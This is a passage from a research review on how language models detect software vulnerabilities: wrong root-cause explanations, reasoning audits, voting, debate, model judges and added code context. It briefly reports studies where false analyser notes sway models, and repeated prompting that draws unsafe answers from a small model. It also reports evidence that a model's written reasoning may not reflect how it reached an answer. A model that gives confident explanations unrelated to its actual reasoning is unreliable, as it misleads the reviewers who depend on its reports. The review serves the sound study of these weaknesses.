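A correct verdict can rest on a false explanation, and a benchmark that scores only "vulnerable" or "safe" will not detect this. Suppose the lamp shop's search code allows an injection through `name`, while `user` comes from the login system and is always safe. If a model reports that the code is vulnerable because an attacker controls `user`, the verdict is right and the model gets full marks. A developer who trusts the report then adds a check on `user` and leaves the injection through `name` unfixed.

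### How often the cause is wrong

SecLLMHolmes found correct verdicts with false explanations in 2023. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how common they are in *Beyond True or False*. In their opening example, a call to the C function `strncpy` reads past the end of its input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the code as vulnerable, but it attributed the vulnerability to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice.

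The main test covered ten models from 2025 or earlier, ranging from small open ones such as Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model was given 114 published vulnerabilities and the patched version of each, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of weakness to look for. It had to give a verdict and a root cause.

GPT-5 wrote the reference causes from the CVE descriptions, the fixes and the developers' discussions. For 100 of the 114, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's version, and their conclusions matched it every time. The evidence for the other 14 was unclear, and people decided the cause. GPT-5 then judged whether each model's root cause matched the reference. When the researchers checked 400 of these judgments, they overturned 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches.

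Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong explanation, or about 29% after correcting for the judge's errors. The share was 35% with the neutral prompt and 26% when the prompt named the weakness. It was much higher for some models. With the neutral prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for under 10% of them, so at least seven in eight of its correct detections had a wrong cause.

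The paper describes these explanations as "hallucinated or causally wrong", and most were causally wrong. The models typically ignored evidence against their conclusion, such as an existing check, or misread what the code does. They invented variables or function calls less often.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. One person graded explanations for 251 vulnerable functions and gave full marks to 93.6% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The grading may have been generous, though. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised only 76% of the study's functions as vulnerable, yet 91% of its graded explanations got full marks for correctness. These figures are inconsistent unless the graded sample left out most of the model's misses. The study also included no safe code, and the models may have seen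 the published vulnerabilities in training.

### Making each step name its grounds

Lu and colleagues also trained models to reason in a stricter format, with a method called DAGVUL. The name comes from "directed acyclic graph", a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Here the points are steps of reasoning, and each step has to name the earlier steps it relies on. For the lamp shop, the graph might look like this:

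1. Fact: `name` comes from a web request.
2. Fact: the code pastes `name` into a query.
3. Fact: the database runs the query.
4. Inference from 1 and 2: a visitor can change the query.
5. Conclusion from 3 and 4: the code has an SQL injection.

A model that attributes a vulnerability to `user` must list "`user` comes from the visitor" as a fact, which a reader can verify. A graph's conclusion can also be that a check makes the code safe.

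The team first fine-tuned models on 8,157 such graphs, which DeepSeek-R1 had written. It then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for graphs that had no loose ends and for conclusions that agreed with the reference. The test set had 114 samples, half of them vulnerable. These are the results for the small open model Qwen3-8B with the neutral prompt, with counts worked back from the paper's percentages:

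| Version of Qwen3-8B | Found with the right cause (of 57) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prose, no extra training | 44 | 33 | 66% |
| Step-by-step prose, fine-tuned | 49 | 46 | 64% |
| Graph, no extra training | 32 | 17 | 60% |
| Graph, full DAGVUL training | 33 | 3 | 71% |

DAGVUL nearly eliminated false alarms, but the model found fewer vulnerabilities than it did with ordinary prose. The graph format alone lowered the F1 score, and so did reinforcement learning on prose (58%), so the improvement came from combining the two. In an exploratory test with the same prompt, Claude Code and Codex scored 78% and 81% without this training, though as agents they could look up the surrounding code.

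### Auditing an explanation as a series of states

Comparing an explanation with a reference works only for vulnerabilities that people already understand. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERA, which compares the explanation with the code instead. VERA covers five classes of error in C and C++: use-after-free, double free, memory leaks, null pointer dereferences, and failure to release other resources such as open files.

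VERA treats a block of memory as something that passes through states. A program allocates it, uses it and frees it. Using it after that is a use-after-free, and freeing it again is a double free. The paper's main example, abridged here and with some shorter variable names, contains a use-after-free:

```c
void evict_entry(cache_t *c, int k) {
  entry_t *e = cache_lookup(c, k);            // 1
  if (!e) return;                             // 2
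  cache_remove(c, k);  /* removes entry e */  // 3
  if (--e->refs == 0) {                       // 4
    free(e->name);                            // 5
    free(e);                                  // 6
  }
  audit_log("evicted %d: %s", k, e->name);    // 7
}
```

`e` points to a cache entry, and `refs` counts how many parts of the program still need it. When the count reaches zero, lines 5 and 6 free the entry and its name, and line 7 then reads the freed name. The comment on line 3 is out of date, because `cache_remove` now only removes the key from an index and doesn't free anything. The model relied on the comment and reported that line 3 frees `e`, making line 4 the use-after-free. Its verdict was right, but its explanation identified a harmless line as the bug. A second language model, asked to judge the explanation, was misled by the same comment.

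VERA handles the example like this:

1. The model fills in a structured record instead of writing prose. It lists the pointer `e` and the operations it has noticed: the lookup, the removal and the access to `e->refs`.
2. It gives the state of `e` after each operation: allocated after line 1, freed after line 3, and accessed while freed on line 4.
3. It names the rule that the code breaks and gives its verdict.
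4. A conventional program parses the source code and compares it with the list. The record leaves out the two `free` calls and the access on line 7.
5. A language model looks for assumptions that the code does not support, and flags the claim that `cache_remove` frees `e`.
6. The conventional program checks every change of state. Nothing on line 3 frees memory, so the change from allocated to freed is an error.

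Five further checks look for undeclared paths, code that can never run, operations missing from the sequence, other pointers to the same memory, and verdicts that contradict the record. The example has a correct verdict but also a list of major errors.

### How well the audit works

No collection of labelled reasoning errors existed, so Hu and colleagues made one. They took records written by Claude Sonnet 5, planted a known error in each of 2,768 copies, and counted how many the relevant check caught. They also counted how often a check went off when the planted error was of a different type:

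| Check | Planted errors caught | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations listed | 53–68% | 0% |
| Unsupported assumptions* | 20–100% | 0–14% |
| Paths declared | 100% | 0% |
| Code that can never run | 44–91% | 0% |
| Operations missing from the sequence | 59–71% | 0% |
| Changes of state | 100% | 1–5% |
| Other pointers to the same memory* | 17–100% | 1–25% |
| Verdict fits the record | 100% | 0–2% |

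The ranges cover the five classes of error. For the two checks marked with an asterisk, which depend mainly on a language model, they also cover three judge models. Of the checks, the search for unsupported assumptions most directly targets the stale comment, but with GPT-4.1 as judge, it caught only 33% of the planted errors in use-after-free records.

Planted errors are more clear-cut than real ones, and the paper's results on real explanations are harder to interpret. It reports that an ordinary language-model judge misses 87% of the reasoning errors. But it treats everything VERA flags as a real error, so the figure measures how often the judge disagrees with VERA's flags.

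VERA also flagged correct and incorrect verdicts about equally often. It found wrong changes of state in 39% of the records in each group, and verdicts that did not fit the record in 64% of the correct cases and 59% of the incorrect ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. They suggest that analysts use VERA to filter out hallucinated reports, but discarding the flagged reports would remove correct and incorrect verdicts at about the same rate. VERA looks more useful for showing a reviewer which step to check.

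People can misjudge explanations too. Before building VERA, the team had two experts review free-form explanations of 64 use-after-free vulnerabilities and their patched versions. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as earlier CVEs, in 44% of its answers, and the experts rated 61% of those claims wrong. (GPT-5.6 Sol never cited any.) In the paper's example, Sonnet 5 cited CVE-2019-6974 for the Linux function `kvm_ioctl_create_device`. The paper objects that this CVE is a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free. However, the citation had some basis, because the public CVE entry describes a reference-counting error in that same function that leads to a use-after-free.

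### What a wrong reason costs

A wrong explanation can lead a reviewer to dismiss a real vulnerability. A reviewer who gets the report on `evict_entry` will look up `cache_remove`, see that it frees nothing, and probably close the report as a false positive, leaving the flaw on line 7 in the code. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

If the reviewer accepts the report, the patch may go in the wrong place. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tested this by giving GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 vulnerable functions, with or without a hint about which line to fix. Out of 230 vulnerabilities, the models repaired an average of 54.3 with the right line, 46.3 with no hint and 42.7 with a wrong line. A wrong hint was only slightly worse than none, perhaps because the models also had a description of the vulnerability that helped them ignore the hint.

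The place where a program crashes can also mislead agents. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, describe a vulnerability in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler miscounted the arguments of certain calls, and mruby later crashed while running the compiled code. The developers corrected the count, whereas an agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped that crash, but the compiler still miscounted, so a similar call could still read memory out of bounds. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed something outside the functions listed in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed one of the listed functions in 64% of its patches for those tasks.

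It isn't always obvious which defect is the root cause, though. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable ground truth for root causes. Some explanations that Lu and colleagues counted as wrong may have named a different but defensible cause.

Explanations based on superficial features also tend to fail when the code changes slightly. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small test programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables and adding dead code. With the neutral prompt, the average F1 score for correct reasoning fell from 53% to 27%.

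Newer agents have a similar weakness. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, made everyday edits to vulnerable programs, such as moving repeated code into a helper function, and tested that each program still behaved the same and still had its vulnerability. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol triggered the vulnerability in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and 36.8% on the edited code. With four times the budget, the gap was still about 20 percentage points. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form. They also didn't check the agent's explanations, so the result shows that its success depends on how the code is laid out, but not that its reasons were wrong.

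### Does a flawed explanation mean the verdict was luck?

A correct verdict does not necessarily rest on the explanation given with it, because the text a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from outside security. A model may miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 and get the right perimeter without mentioning the mistake. Researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying digits.

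A model could likewise recognise the use-after-free in `evict_entry` from the two `free` calls and the later access, and still wrongly name line 3 as the cause in its explanation. Even a flawless explanation doesn't prove that the model followed the steps it describes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on judging the importance of reasoning steps, cites work showing that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when solving the task requires it. The written steps are therefore probably more informative for a flaw spread over several functions than for one that a model recognises immediately.

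The verdicts themselves are better evidence of luck. A model that has detected a flaw should change its verdict when a patch removes the flaw. In the main test by Lu and colleagues, half of the samples were patched, and the ten models were right 52.5% of the time, while guessing at random would have given 50%. Many of their correct verdicts must have been luck, whatever explanations they gave. The newer models that Hu and colleagues reviewed by hand did little better on use-after-free vulnerabilities and their patches. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were both right 59% of the time, and they called both the original and the patched code vulnerable in 33% and 42% of the pairs, respectively. They saw only part of each program, so some of those errors may reflect missing context.

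## Does asking again, or asking another model, help?

Asking a model again can find more real vulnerabilities if the engineer keeps every finding from every run, but this raises recall at the expense of precision. Precision improves if the engineer keeps only findings that several runs reported, though this can discard real vulnerabilities that the model reports only occasionally. Both approaches depend on the runs making different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. Voting, debate between models and using a second model as a judge all have this problem.

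### Keep everything, or keep what recurs

Suppose a model reports each real vulnerability in 70% of its runs and each of its possible false findings in 20%, and that the runs are independent. An engineer runs it five times. A finding with probability *p* then appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, and in at least three runs with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

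For a codebase with 100 real vulnerabilities and 300 possible false findings, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Real ones kept | False ones kept | Report contains | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 70% | 20% | 70 real, 60 false | 54% |
| At least one run of five | 99.8% | 67% | 100 real, 202 false | 33% |
| At least two | 97% | 26% | 97 real, 79 false | 55% |
| At least three | 84% | 6% | 84 real, 17 false | 83% |
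| All five | 17% | 0.03% | 17 real, almost none false | 99% |

The three-of-five rule beats a single run on both counts, but only because 70% is above one half and 20% is below it. If the model reports a vulnerability in 30% of its runs, at least one of five runs will report it 83% of the time, but three or more will report it only 16% of the time. For the vulnerability in Sean Heelan's experiment, which the model found in 8% of runs, the figures are 34% and 0.5%.

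A false finding that appears in every run passes every rule in the table. In Snyk's benchmark, a three-of-five rule would have removed 104 of the 161 findings outside the reference set, but no rule based on agreement between runs could have removed the 22 that appeared every time. Requiring different models to agree can remove an even larger share of findings. If Echo had kept only the findings that all three of its models reported, only one of 121 would have remained.

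### Runs are less independent than they look

The table also treats every real vulnerability as equally easy to find. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) shows that this can be far from true. The researchers ran a scanner based on GPT-5 mini ten times on the same version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, and together the runs reported 243 different findings, so an average run contained about 55% of the total. If every finding had a 55% chance of appearing in each run, about one of the 243 would be expected to appear in all ten runs and about one in only a single run. Instead, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 appeared in only one.

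More runs still helped. Three runs contained 76% of the 243 findings on average, and five contained 86%. The second run added about 32 new findings and the third about 18. Some of these findings may not be vulnerabilities, and the paper cautions that recall may grow more slowly than the number of findings.

In the extreme case, a model always reports the same 70% of the real vulnerabilities and the same 20% of the possible false findings. A single run has the same rates as a single run in the table, but five runs produce five identical lists, so neither rule changes the result.

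Real models fall somewhere between the two extremes. One way to describe this is to let the chance of detection vary from case to case according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities with two parameters. If every vulnerability has a 50% chance of detection, five runs all miss it 3% of the time. If the chance follows a Beta(3.4, 3.4) distribution, it still averages 50% but typically lies between about 32% and 68%. Five runs then all miss with probability

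3.4/6.8 × 4.4/7.8 × 5.4/8.8 × 6.4/9.8 × 7.4/10.8 ≈ 8%.

Each factor is the chance that the next run also misses. This chance rises from 50% to 69% because vulnerabilities still missed after several runs tend to be the hard ones. After five misses, a sixth run has a 29% chance of finding the vulnerability.

The two parameters add up to 6.8, the value of κ in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, again assuming that κ means the same there as in *HoF-Bench*.

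*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found that repeated attempts soon stopped producing new successes. Agents tried to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities and succeeded with 56 in one run and 52 in a second run with the same setup. If all the vulnerabilities had been equally hard, the two runs together should have reproduced about 79, but they reproduced 63. A third attempt at the remaining 37 added one success, and further attempts added none.

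A model that misses a flaw in a few runs may still find it in later ones. If it has a 1% chance of reporting the flaw in each run, it will miss it in all of five runs 95% of the time, but will probably report it at least once in 150. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured this effect outside security, using prompts that try to draw unsafe answers from a model. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 prompts in five attempts each. In a separate set of 150 attempts at each of these prompts, it gave at least one unsafe answer to 790 of them, or 16%.

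They could also partly predict which prompts these would be, using features such as similarity to prompts that had already produced an unsafe answer. The share was 41% in the tenth of prompts they ranked as riskiest. A scanner might likewise use its extra runs on code similar to code where it has already found something, although this experiment did not test that.

### One strong model or many cheap ones

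A model tends to miss the same vulnerabilities each time it is asked, so asking a different model can make more sense than asking the same one again. On the production codebase that Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned, the best configuration found only 60% of what all the models found together.

In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, reaching at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more of the benchmark's 50 CVEs cost $41 in repeated scans with the model that did best in a single pass. A portfolio of cheap models reached the same goal for under $1.

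The difference is large, but it comes from CVEs that the researchers had picked for their instability. Ordinary code may contain some vulnerabilities that no cheap model would find, however many times it was run. The comparison also changes both the price per scan and the variety of models, so it doesn't show how much the variety contributed. The goal counts only CVEs found, but a portfolio that keeps every finding also collects every model's false ones, and an hour of an engineer's time spent on those would cost more than the $40 saved.

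### When everyone agrees on a mistake

Different models learn from much of the same text and can share its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited in *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More capable models did so more often. The 60% figure must come from questions with more than two options, because two wrong answers always match when the only choices are "vulnerable" and "safe". *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* found safe samples that every model it tested flagged as vulnerable.

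Agarwal spent 31 days searching for defects with teams of agents. More than 80 agents working on the encryption library OpenSSL all made the same mistake. They reported a "padding oracle", a flaw in which a program reacts differently to correctly and incorrectly padded messages, which lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending many altered copies and watching the reactions. Ten agents assigned to review the finding all confirmed it.

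They had all wrongly assumed that correct padding means the program has recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered copy that happens to have correct padding produces a wrong key and fails a later check. To the attacker, this looks the same as incorrect padding. Another agent with a fresh context settled the question by compiling OpenSSL and running three test cases, which gave identical results whether the wrong key came from correct or incorrect padding.

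The agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw, an integer overflow in the colour-management library lcms2, because the smallest file that could trigger it seemed to be 174 MB, too big for a plausible attack. An agent with a different task then tried other values for the dimensions used in the overflowing calculation and found a trigger of 4.8 KB. The flaw became CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not by itself raise confidence in a finding. This goes a bit far, because agreement does carry information when models report real flaws more often than false ones, although 80 agents that share an assumption provide little more evidence than one.

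Models from a different family caught some errors that the others had missed. Agarwal used mostly Claude models, and OpenAI's Codex found problems in 3 of 19 proposed fixes for the file-system library libfuse that the Claude agents had approved. Across the whole project, about five of the roughly 135 rejections came from reviewers from another family, which caught false candidates that had survived the earlier stages.

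### Voting on the verdict

In a method usually called self-consistency, the software samples several answers from the same model at a temperature above zero and returns the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting this way among 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's old PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can work on such problems even if the model is right only 30% of the time, because the wrong answers are scattered over many numbers.

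When a model is asked whether code is vulnerable or safe, only one answer is wrong, so all its wrong answers agree. Majority voting therefore helps only with code on which the model is right more than half the time. A vote among five independent answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect on hard science questions with small models. For most problems, a vote among 64 answers did worse than a single answer. The paper also tested two easily computed warning signs, how strongly the answers agreed and how uncertain the model was about individual tokens, but neither identified when users should avoid voting.

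*Mind the Gap* (2026) found a small benefit from voting across repeated passes on a task close to vulnerability detection. Its system checks proposals in online organisations whose members vote on code to run, and looks for proposals whose code doesn't match the description. With GPT-4o, a single pass caught 93.2% of the malicious proposals, and a vote among three passes caught 97.7%. Using five or seven passes brought no further improvement. The entire gain in recall came from two borderline proposals.

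The most telling result on actual vulnerabilities comes from Rajan (2026), in *MultiVer*, an earlier version of *Recall Without Discrimination*. The system uses agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, and its security agent already takes a vote among three answers. Rajan compared two ways of combining the agents' verdicts on vulnerable Python functions and their patched versions:

| How the agents' verdicts combine | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged |
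|---|---|---|
| Flag if the security or the correctness agent objects | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Weighted vote of all the agents | 37.7% | 35.3% |

Changing the rule more than halved the number of functions the system flagged, but the system did not tell vulnerable functions from patched ones under either rule. Voting can amplify a difference between real and false findings, but in this case there was almost none.

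A more elaborate approach is to train several models to complement each other. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested methods that train copies of one model on different selections of the data, or that combine different models. Most of these methods improved results on three older datasets. One of the three, BigVul, is known to inflate detectors' scores. Rajan cites a model with an F1 score of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul, a more realistic dataset, so the improvements may not carry over.

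### Measuring the disagreement

Instead of choosing a winner, software can use disagreement between runs as a warning. Semantic entropy does this by sorting the answers into groups that mean the same thing and measuring how spread out they are:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose a model examines the lamp shop ten times. Six runs report an injection through `name`, three report one through `user`, and one calls the code safe. H is then about 1.3 bits. If all ten runs gave the same explanation, H would be zero. A plain vote would record nine to one for "vulnerable" and hide the fact that the runs disagree about the cause.

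*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapted the method to models that write programs. The adapted method groups the programs by what they do and gives no answer if the entropy exceeds a threshold. *Code-MUE* (2026) argues that versions designed for ordinary prose often fail to distinguish harmless differences in code from serious logic errors, and it compares programs by running them.

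Neither paper tested vulnerability reports, and the method would be harder to apply to them. Reports are prose and can't be executed to check whether they describe the same flaw, so another model would probably have to compare them. Low entropy also doesn't reveal mistakes that a model makes every time. All 25 of Snyk's runs reported SQL injection in the dummy database function, so if their explanations matched too, the entropy would be zero and the finding would look completely reliable.

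### Letting models argue

In a debate, unlike a vote, models read one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonVul, a system with three agents. One checks the code against security rules, another compares it with past vulnerabilities, and the third starts from a hypothetical attack and works back to the code that would allow it. If their verdicts differ, each agent reads the others' reasoning and then defends or revises its own. If they still disagree after two rounds, the system labels the code safe.

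In one of the paper's examples, two agents considered a Linux kernel function safe. The third correctly suspected that a very large input could cause an integer overflow, and persuaded the other two. A majority vote on their initial answers would have missed the vulnerability.

The main measure was the share of pairs in which the system judged both the vulnerable function and its patched version correctly. On the validation data, this share was 21.7% with a majority vote, 26.5% after one round of debate and 30.4% after two. Further rounds lowered it, which the paper attributes to the growing length of the text. Flipping a coin for each function would get both right 25% of the time, so voting did worse than chance and debate somewhat better. On the test set, ReasonVul got 40% of pairs right, compared with 22% for the best rival system, but it still flagged 40% of the patched functions as vulnerable.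 The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better with or without a debate.

Debate can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. The final verdicts omitted 37 vulnerabilities that the rule-checking agent or the agent that compares past cases had found.

The paper makes a much stronger claim for debate that doesn't fit its other results. It reports that, of the 542 functions on which the agents first disagreed, debate reached the right verdict on 389 (72%) and majority voting on only 49 (9%). Voting would then be about 31% accurate on the whole test set, but the paper reports 55% on the validation data.

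### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that reads a finding and accepts or rejects it. Judges are quite reliable when they only have to decide whether a finding matches a known vulnerability, as in benchmarks. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), such a judge agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 findings and rejected a correct match in the other two. The judge that Lu and colleagues used also made more mistakes when it rejected a match than when it accepted one.

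Judging is much harder when the model isn't given the answer. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, ran four static analysers on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java test programs, and kept every program that at least one of them flagged, including over 92% of the safe ones. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or a DeepSeek model then reviewed the alerts. The best set-up cut the share of safe programs flagged to 6.3% and raised precision from roughly 54% to 93%, but it also rejected 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%.

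On newer C and C++ alerts, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 95.5% of the false ones, and 95.5% of the alerts it rejected were false. Both percentages would fit a sample with only 22 false alerts, if the agent recognised 21 of them and wrongly rejected one real vulnerability.

Models that judge candidate findings also vary between runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a search for programming errors that can trap an AI agent in an endless loop. Its static analysis found the same 340 candidates every time, but the model that filtered them kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real errors in three runs. Repeating only the search therefore won't make the final list stable, because the list still depends on a single run of the filter.

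A model's verdict can also depend on what it is told before it sees the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an earlier analysis had found a piece of code either safe or vulnerable. This changed how often the models flagged code by an average of 23.5%. Recall and false alarms rose and fell together, so precision hardly changed. Models that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often failed to identify the actual flaw. However, the models had at most ten words to explain their verdict, which may have limited their reasoning.

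Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that a false claim does more damage when it is reassuring. They gave models C and C++ functions with notes that looked like the output of a static analyser. Some notes falsely said that a check was in place. One, for instance, claimed that line 12 checked whether a number was negative, when line 12 only contained `return -1;`. Other notes falsely said that a patched function lacked a check. These are the results for the model deepseek-chat:

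| | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions judged correctly (false notes say a check exists) | 75% | 64% |
| Patched functions judged correctly (false notes say a check is missing) | 67% | 79% |

A false alarm prompted the model to search for the check, which it usually found, but it tended to accept a false assurance without searching. Across seven other models, false assurances also had more influence on average than false alarms, though the effect varied between models.

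Shahriar and colleagues gave their models only a verdict, whereas Liu and Gao's notes contained claims about particular lines, which a model can check. That may explain why a false "vulnerable" did harm in the first study but not in the second. If so, a judge should get the specific claim and its location, without the first model's verdict or confidence. Agarwal similarly gives some reviewers only the claim, without the argument for it.

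Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Liu and Gao's most promising instruction failed when they tested it on new functions. Checking each note in a separate call and then showing the model which ones had failed worked better. When the notes contained false assurances, this method raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain could have been due to chance.

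### When variation is an advantage

Neef and colleagues recommend running a scan several times because a single result is hard to trust. Repeated runs are also useful when a reliable check follows. A false finding then only adds the work of checking it, so it makes sense to keep everything that any run reports. Variation between runs becomes useful because a model that sometimes looks in an odd place may find a vulnerability that other runs miss, and the check filters out its mistakes. For example, repeated attempts increased the agents' successes in *Patch-to-PoC* from 56 to 64.

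How good does the check have to be? With the same five independent runs as before, 100 real vulnerabilities and 300 possible false findings, the alternatives look like this:

| Method | Report contains | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what appears in three of five runs | 84 real, 17 false | 83% |
| Keep everything, then use a judge like Xiong and Zhang's best | 78 real, 14 false | 85% |
| Keep everything, then use a check that passes 90% of real and 10% of false findings | 90 real, 20 false | 82% |
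| Keep everything, then use a perfect check | 100 real, none false | 100% |

A judge that rejects 22% of real vulnerabilities does no better here than simple voting, even though it reads about 300 findings. A somewhat better check finds more vulnerabilities than voting at almost the same precision. Voting also looks better in this example than it would in practice, because it depends on false findings rarely recurring. A check that runs the code can reject a mistake even if the model repeats it in every run, as the three test cases did with OpenSSL.

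Giving agents different assignments can also produce more useful variation than random sampling does. Agarwal gave each agent a different part of the program to search and different background material, such as past vulnerabilities or the most frequently edited files. Two agents with different assignments are less likely to miss the same flaw than two runs of the same prompt.

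## Does giving the model more code or retrieved knowledge help?

More code helps when the model needs information from outside the function under review to judge whether it is vulnerable. Notes on past vulnerabilities can help a model find more flaws, but they also tend to produce more false alarms, and the gains often shrink with other models or other code. Researchers call both methods retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant code or notes and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

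Suppose the lamp shop's search function calls `sanitize(name)` before it builds the query. The definition of `sanitize`, the code that calls the search function and the settings that control who can open the page are surrounding code. An account of an SQL injection in some other shop, with its cause and its fix, is security knowledge. It describes a different program, so it can suggest what to look for but not what this program does. Retrieval follows the same four steps for both:

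| Step | Surrounding code | Security knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Record which function calls which | Store past vulnerabilities with causes and fixes |
| Query | Start from the function under review | Describe the function or the suspected flaw |
| Select | Follow calls and definitions up to a limit | Pick the most similar entries |
| Insert | Add the code to the prompt | Add the entries to the prompt |

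An agent can fetch code without an index, by searching for `def sanitize` when it comes across the name.

### Fetching the surrounding code

The limit matters because the number of called functions grows quickly with call depth. If every function calls five others, there are 30 functions within two calls of the starting point and 155 within three.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, argue that earlier tests underrated models by showing them too little code. Their example is a function that assembled a long message from pieces and stored its length in a type that cannot hold numbers above 65,535. When a message exceeded that limit, the stored length wrapped around to a small number, so the program reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The developers fixed this with a larger type.

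GPT-4o was given only the fixed function and still labeled it vulnerable because `erealloc`, which allocates the memory, might fail and return null. This was plausible, since the standard function `realloc` does return null when it fails. But when `erealloc` fails, it calls `eprintf`, and a line there, two calls away from the function GPT-4o was given, ends the program.

The team's test framework, CORRECT, supplies such code by collecting the functions that the code under review calls, to a depth of two calls, along with type definitions and global variables. It then keeps the parts relevant to the vulnerable lines. The full dataset has 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. The added context averages about 13,200 tokens, more than eight times the length of the code under review.

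The researchers tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. Without context, most models were 50% to 55% accurate, about as good as guessing. With context and a new way of grading, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%, and its precision rose from just over 50% to almost 80%. It judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### How much of the gain came from the grading?

That comparison changes both the context and the grading. Under the new grading, a finding on vulnerable code counts only if it names the right cause. An alarm on patched code counts as false only if it concerns the flaw that the patch fixed. If it concerns another issue, the software prompts the model to ignore that issue and look again, up to four times.

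Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 vulnerable functions, 40 of them for the right reason. It also flags 55 of the patched versions, but only 10 of those alarms concern the old flaw. Leaving out the repeated attempts, the two ways of grading give these results:

| Grading | Correct findings | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 60 | 55 | 52% | 53% |
| Cause must match | 40 | 10 | 80% | 65% |

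The model's answers are the same in both rows, yet the improvement is about as large as the one reported for DeepSeek-R1. The new grading is defensible, since a patched function may well contain some other flaw. But because the grading changed too, the rise to 67% can't be credited to context alone. Li and colleagues also ran the models with context under the old grading, but they base their main conclusion on the results with both changes.

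The prompts also described the true type of weakness and marked the relevant lines with a comment. A scanner searching unfamiliar code has neither hint, so the 67% is closer to a score for reviewing alerts than for finding vulnerabilities.

CORRECT also leaves out the functions that call the code under review. It therefore would not have prevented the false report of a memory leak in the Linux kernel, where the calling function did the cleanup. It would also miss an `isalnum` check that runs before the lamp shop's search function.

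Models also misjudged patches even when given context. On patched samples where DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed, V3 raised 16 false alarms and R1 raised 21. V3 overlooked the patch in 6 of its false alarms, and R1 in 2. In its other 19, R1 noticed the patch but wrongly decided that it was insufficient. In 6 cases, R1 reached the right answer and then reversed it.

The newest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, date from early 2025, so these percentages are out of date. Researchers have since tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B, with retrieved security knowledge.

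### Looking up past vulnerabilities

The best-known system of this kind is Vul-RAG, which Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Vul-RAG*, built to detect flaws in the Linux kernel. It works like this:

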